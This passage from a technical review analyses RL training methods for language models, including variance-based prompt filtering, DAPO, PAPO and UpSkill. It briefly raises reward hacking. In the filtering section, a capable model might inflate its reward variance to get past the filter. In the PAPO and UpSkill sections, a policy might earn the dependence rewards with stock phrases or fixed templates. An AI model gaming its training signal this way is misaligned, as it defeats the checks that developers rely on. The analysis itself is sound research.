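Wang and colleagues also tried filtering attempts instead of prompts. They kept all eight prompts but only the 64 of 128 attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, while the proxy fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering prompts had given 23.6 per cent success. Their explanation is that picking the extremes on a prompt with little real variation amplifies noise.

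They take the 3.9-point gain as a sign that changing the mix of prompts is not the only way filtering helps, but the other 6.8 points appeared only when the mix changed. The proxy values also need caution, because the value for filtering prompts, 1.80, cannot be a retrieval accuracy. If the values are comparable, the model became slightly more successful while its reasoning became much less specific to the prompt.

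### When filtering fails

Reward variance is a poor basis for filtering when much of it comes from chance. Wang and colleagues made the transitions in FrozenLake increasingly random. Filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50 per cent randomness but lost it at 80 to 100 per cent.

Filtering also has little basis for choosing between prompts when they all have similar variance. The researchers propose checking this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 for GRPO on FrozenLake, where it hurt performance. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold. Their explanation for the loss in performance, that the filter discards prompts at random, is also weak, because with 32 prompts of equal variance, a ρ of 0.9 would discard only three. The paper reports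 the loss as 3.0 points in one place and 5.0 in another, so its size is unclear.

A third problem is that filtering can reduce coverage. On Sokoban, lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced peak success from 38 to 29 per cent, and keeping the top quarter of prompts instead of the top half reduced it from 44 to 22 per cent. Wang and colleagues say that strong filtering may narrow exploration and that the right strength depends on the task. They also warn that a capable model might learn to inflate its reward variance to get past the filter.

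DAPO addresses coverage partly through dynamic sampling, which drops prompts whose attempts are all right or all wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) explains that the number of useful prompts per batch otherwise shrinks as the policy improves, which makes the gradient noisier. The extra sampling need not slow training much, because the longest responses usually determine generation time. The system reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

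Wang and colleagues treat DAPO's rule as a special case of theirs, with ρ close to 1. When rewards are either 1 or 0, both rules then select the same prompts, but only DAPO replaces the ones it drops. The rules also differ on Sokoban, where failed attempts can earn slightly different rewards. A variance filter with ρ = 1 would keep a group of such failures that DAPO would discard.

When DAPO refills a batch, it doesn't recover the hard prompts it discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO, by making a fixed number of attempts per prompt, discards most prompts that the policy rarely or nearly always solves, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at hard prompts. For a problem that the policy solves 2 per cent of the time, making 64 attempts instead of 16 cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 72 to 27 per cent. *Learning from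 Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of the rare correct answers on hard prompts.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked near step 75. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together. A shortage of hard problems would be a more natural explanation, though the comparison doesn't test it.

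### Does filtering remove the regularisers' pull or the noise?

Dropping a low-variance prompt removes the regularisers' gradient on that prompt and any noise from its rewards. Wang and colleagues give both as reasons why filtering works.

Their argument about noise depends on a formula for the error of the averaged gradient. If the filter keeps n prompts, the mean squared error is the sum of those prompts' noise variances divided by n². If every prompt had equal noise, going from eight prompts to three would raise the error from one eighth of a prompt's noise variance to one third. Dropping five prompts would reduce the error only if their noise variance were, on average, at least 3.7 times that of the three kept.

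Prompts with low reward variance don't always produce very noisy gradients. Under Dr. GRPO, small differences in reward produce small gradients with small errors. The argument about noise is stronger for GRPO, which magnifies those errors by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and for PPO, whose value network can be wrong about any prompt.

Dr. GRPO does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of rewards, so the regularisers should have a larger share of its update on prompts with low reward variance. If their pull were the main problem, filtering out those prompts should help Dr. GRPO more than GRPO. Instead, Dr. GRPO gained only 0.8 points on average, the least of any variant. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the unfiltered Dr. GRPO run reached only 23 per cent on FrozenLake, compared with 71 per cent for GRPO, so something else may have gone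 wrong.

Runs with both regularisers' coefficients set to zero would also help here. If filtering still improved those runs just as much, the regularisers could not be the reason for the improvement.

A finer test would keep every prompt but remove part of the gradient on the low-variance ones. One run would remove only the regularisers' gradient on those prompts, another only the rewards' gradient, and a third both. If the first run did as well as the third, the harm would come from the regularisers, and if the second did, it would come from noise. The high-variance prompts would need the same weight in every run, because averaging over three prompts instead of eight makes each count for more. Wang and colleagues report neither test.

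### Rewarding dependence on an image

Even with filtering, the objective does not reward dependence on the prompt. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, added such a reward for models that answer questions about images. They had examined 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and attributed 67 per cent to misreading the image.

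Their method, PAPO, samples a response as usual. It then hides 60 per cent of the image, in randomly chosen patches, and computes how probable the same response would have been. The objective gains the term

+ γ · KL( π(·|question, image) ‖ π(·|question, masked image) )

This term has the opposite sign to the usual KL penalty, and both of its distributions come from the policy being trained. It rewards responses that would have been less likely without the full image.

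A large divergence does not guarantee that the response depends on what the image shows. Suppose the mask blacks out the whole image, so that the masked distribution is the same for every image. The average divergence is then the response's dependence on the image plus the divergence of the pooled responses from the response to a black image, by the identity for references that ignore the prompt. A model could increase only the second term by adding a stock phrase whenever the image is not blacked out. In the experiments, complete masking worked less well than masking 60 per cent and led to faster collapse. Wang, Guo and colleagues likewise suggest that complete masking encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

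Average accuracy on the image tests was 49.9 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model, up from 47.9 with GRPO, and 61.7 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, up from 58.8. Gains were larger on tasks that depend heavily on the image, although three quarters of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on those tasks came from one counting test. The researchers also found 30.5 per cent fewer perception errors. The largest reported improvement, from 55.0 per cent with DAPO to 63.2, is inflated because the DAPO run had collapsed.

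The new term can itself cause a collapse, because the divergence has no upper limit and training can increase it at the expense of the answer. With γ = 0.04, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 34.4 per cent. The larger model collapsed at a lower value, 0.02, and began to write words unrelated to the question. As it did so, the reward and the measured divergence fell and entropy rose, with and without the mask.

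The printed formula for the estimate may contribute to this. It resembles Schulman's k3 but inverts the ratio. For a token that is u times as likely with the full image, it gives u − 1 − log u. When u is 100, the formula gives 94, whereas the log-ratio is 4.6. If the code follows the formula, a few tokens could dominate the term.

Three remedies prevented the collapse at γ = 0.02: a stronger KL penalty towards the reference model, a penalty on the policy's entropy, and a penalty on its entropy both with and without the mask. The third gave the best accuracy, but even it failed at γ = 0.04. The entropy penalties have the opposite sign to an entropy bonus, so here discouraging randomness prevented collapse in training with a reward for input dependence.

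### Rewarding dependence on the source of a note

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write notes from agents' past attempts, and gave each token credit for depending on its source. They divided the token's probability given the true source by its average probability given the other sources in the batch, and took the logarithm. The credit was a tenth of the logarithm's absolute value, capped at 0.15.

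The cap limits the incentive to keep increasing the ratio, which is the danger in PAPO. Because of the absolute value, a token that the true source makes 4.5 times less likely earns the same maximum credit as one that it makes 4.5 times more likely. The method can therefore reward a word that fits the other sources better, and the average credit is not an estimate of mutual information.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the first of the two added rewards without the second, which shows how much each contributed to the 16.9-point gain reported earlier. On household tasks, the success rate was 37.1 per cent with the success reward only, 46.0 with the token credit added, and 54.0 with the further reward for improving on existing notes. On WebShop, the rates were 23.3, 40.7 and 42.0 per cent, so nearly all of the gain there came from the token credit.

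Success rates don't show whether the notes became more specific to their sources. A related measure, how often two notes were relevant to the same tasks, gives mixed evidence that they did. With both added rewards, this overlap fell from 24.5 to 15.4 per cent on WebShop but only from 13.6 to 12.9 per cent on household tasks.

### Rewarding dependence on a chosen skill

Mutual information can also organise the variety within a prompt. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put a strategy number from 1 to 5 in front of each problem and reward the model when its response reveals that number. To make five attempts, the model answers once under each number. Writing S for the number, the reward aims to increase I(S;Z|X), which is one part of within-prompt diversity:

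H(Z|X) = I(S;Z|X) + H(Z|X,S)

The first part is the variety that the number controls, and the second is the randomness that remains once the number is fixed. Neither part measures how responses differ between problems. A policy could use the same five templates, one per number, for every problem. It would earn the maximum reward for revealing the number, 2.3 bits, without its responses depending on the problem.

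The method was most effective in a small arithmetic puzzle. With GRPO alone, the model ended up giving nearly the same response every time, and pass@1 and pass@5 were both 79.3 per cent. With the skill reward, pass@5 rose to 89.7 per cent, but pass@1 fell to 39.0 per cent. Different numbers led the model to use different arithmetic operations, so some attempts succeeded where others failed.

The results on grade-school mathematics were mixed. This table shows the change in pass@5 from the untrained model, in percentage points.

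| Model | Reward for correctness only | Correctness and skill rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | +5.2 | −9.8 |

The test had 500 questions, so Llama's advantage from the skill reward is four questions. Shah, Yang and colleagues also report the best of several successful runs for the two larger models, which can exaggerate a gain. Still, the skill reward alone, without any reward for correctness, raised Qwen's pass@5 by 5.2 points, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from spreading attempts over methods the model could already use.

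In the arithmetic puzzle, combining the skill reward with a KL penalty improved pass@5 by about 3 per cent on average for a weaker starting model, but for a stronger one, the penalty worked best without the skill reward. The researchers suggest that the penalty limits the exploration that the skill reward encourages.

The strategy number also complicates the measurement of input dependence. The model reads the number as part of its input, so a cross-scoring test that treats each combination of problem and number as a separate prompt would count dependence on the number as dependence on the prompt. To detect template collapse in such a model, a developer should compare responses to different problems under the same number.
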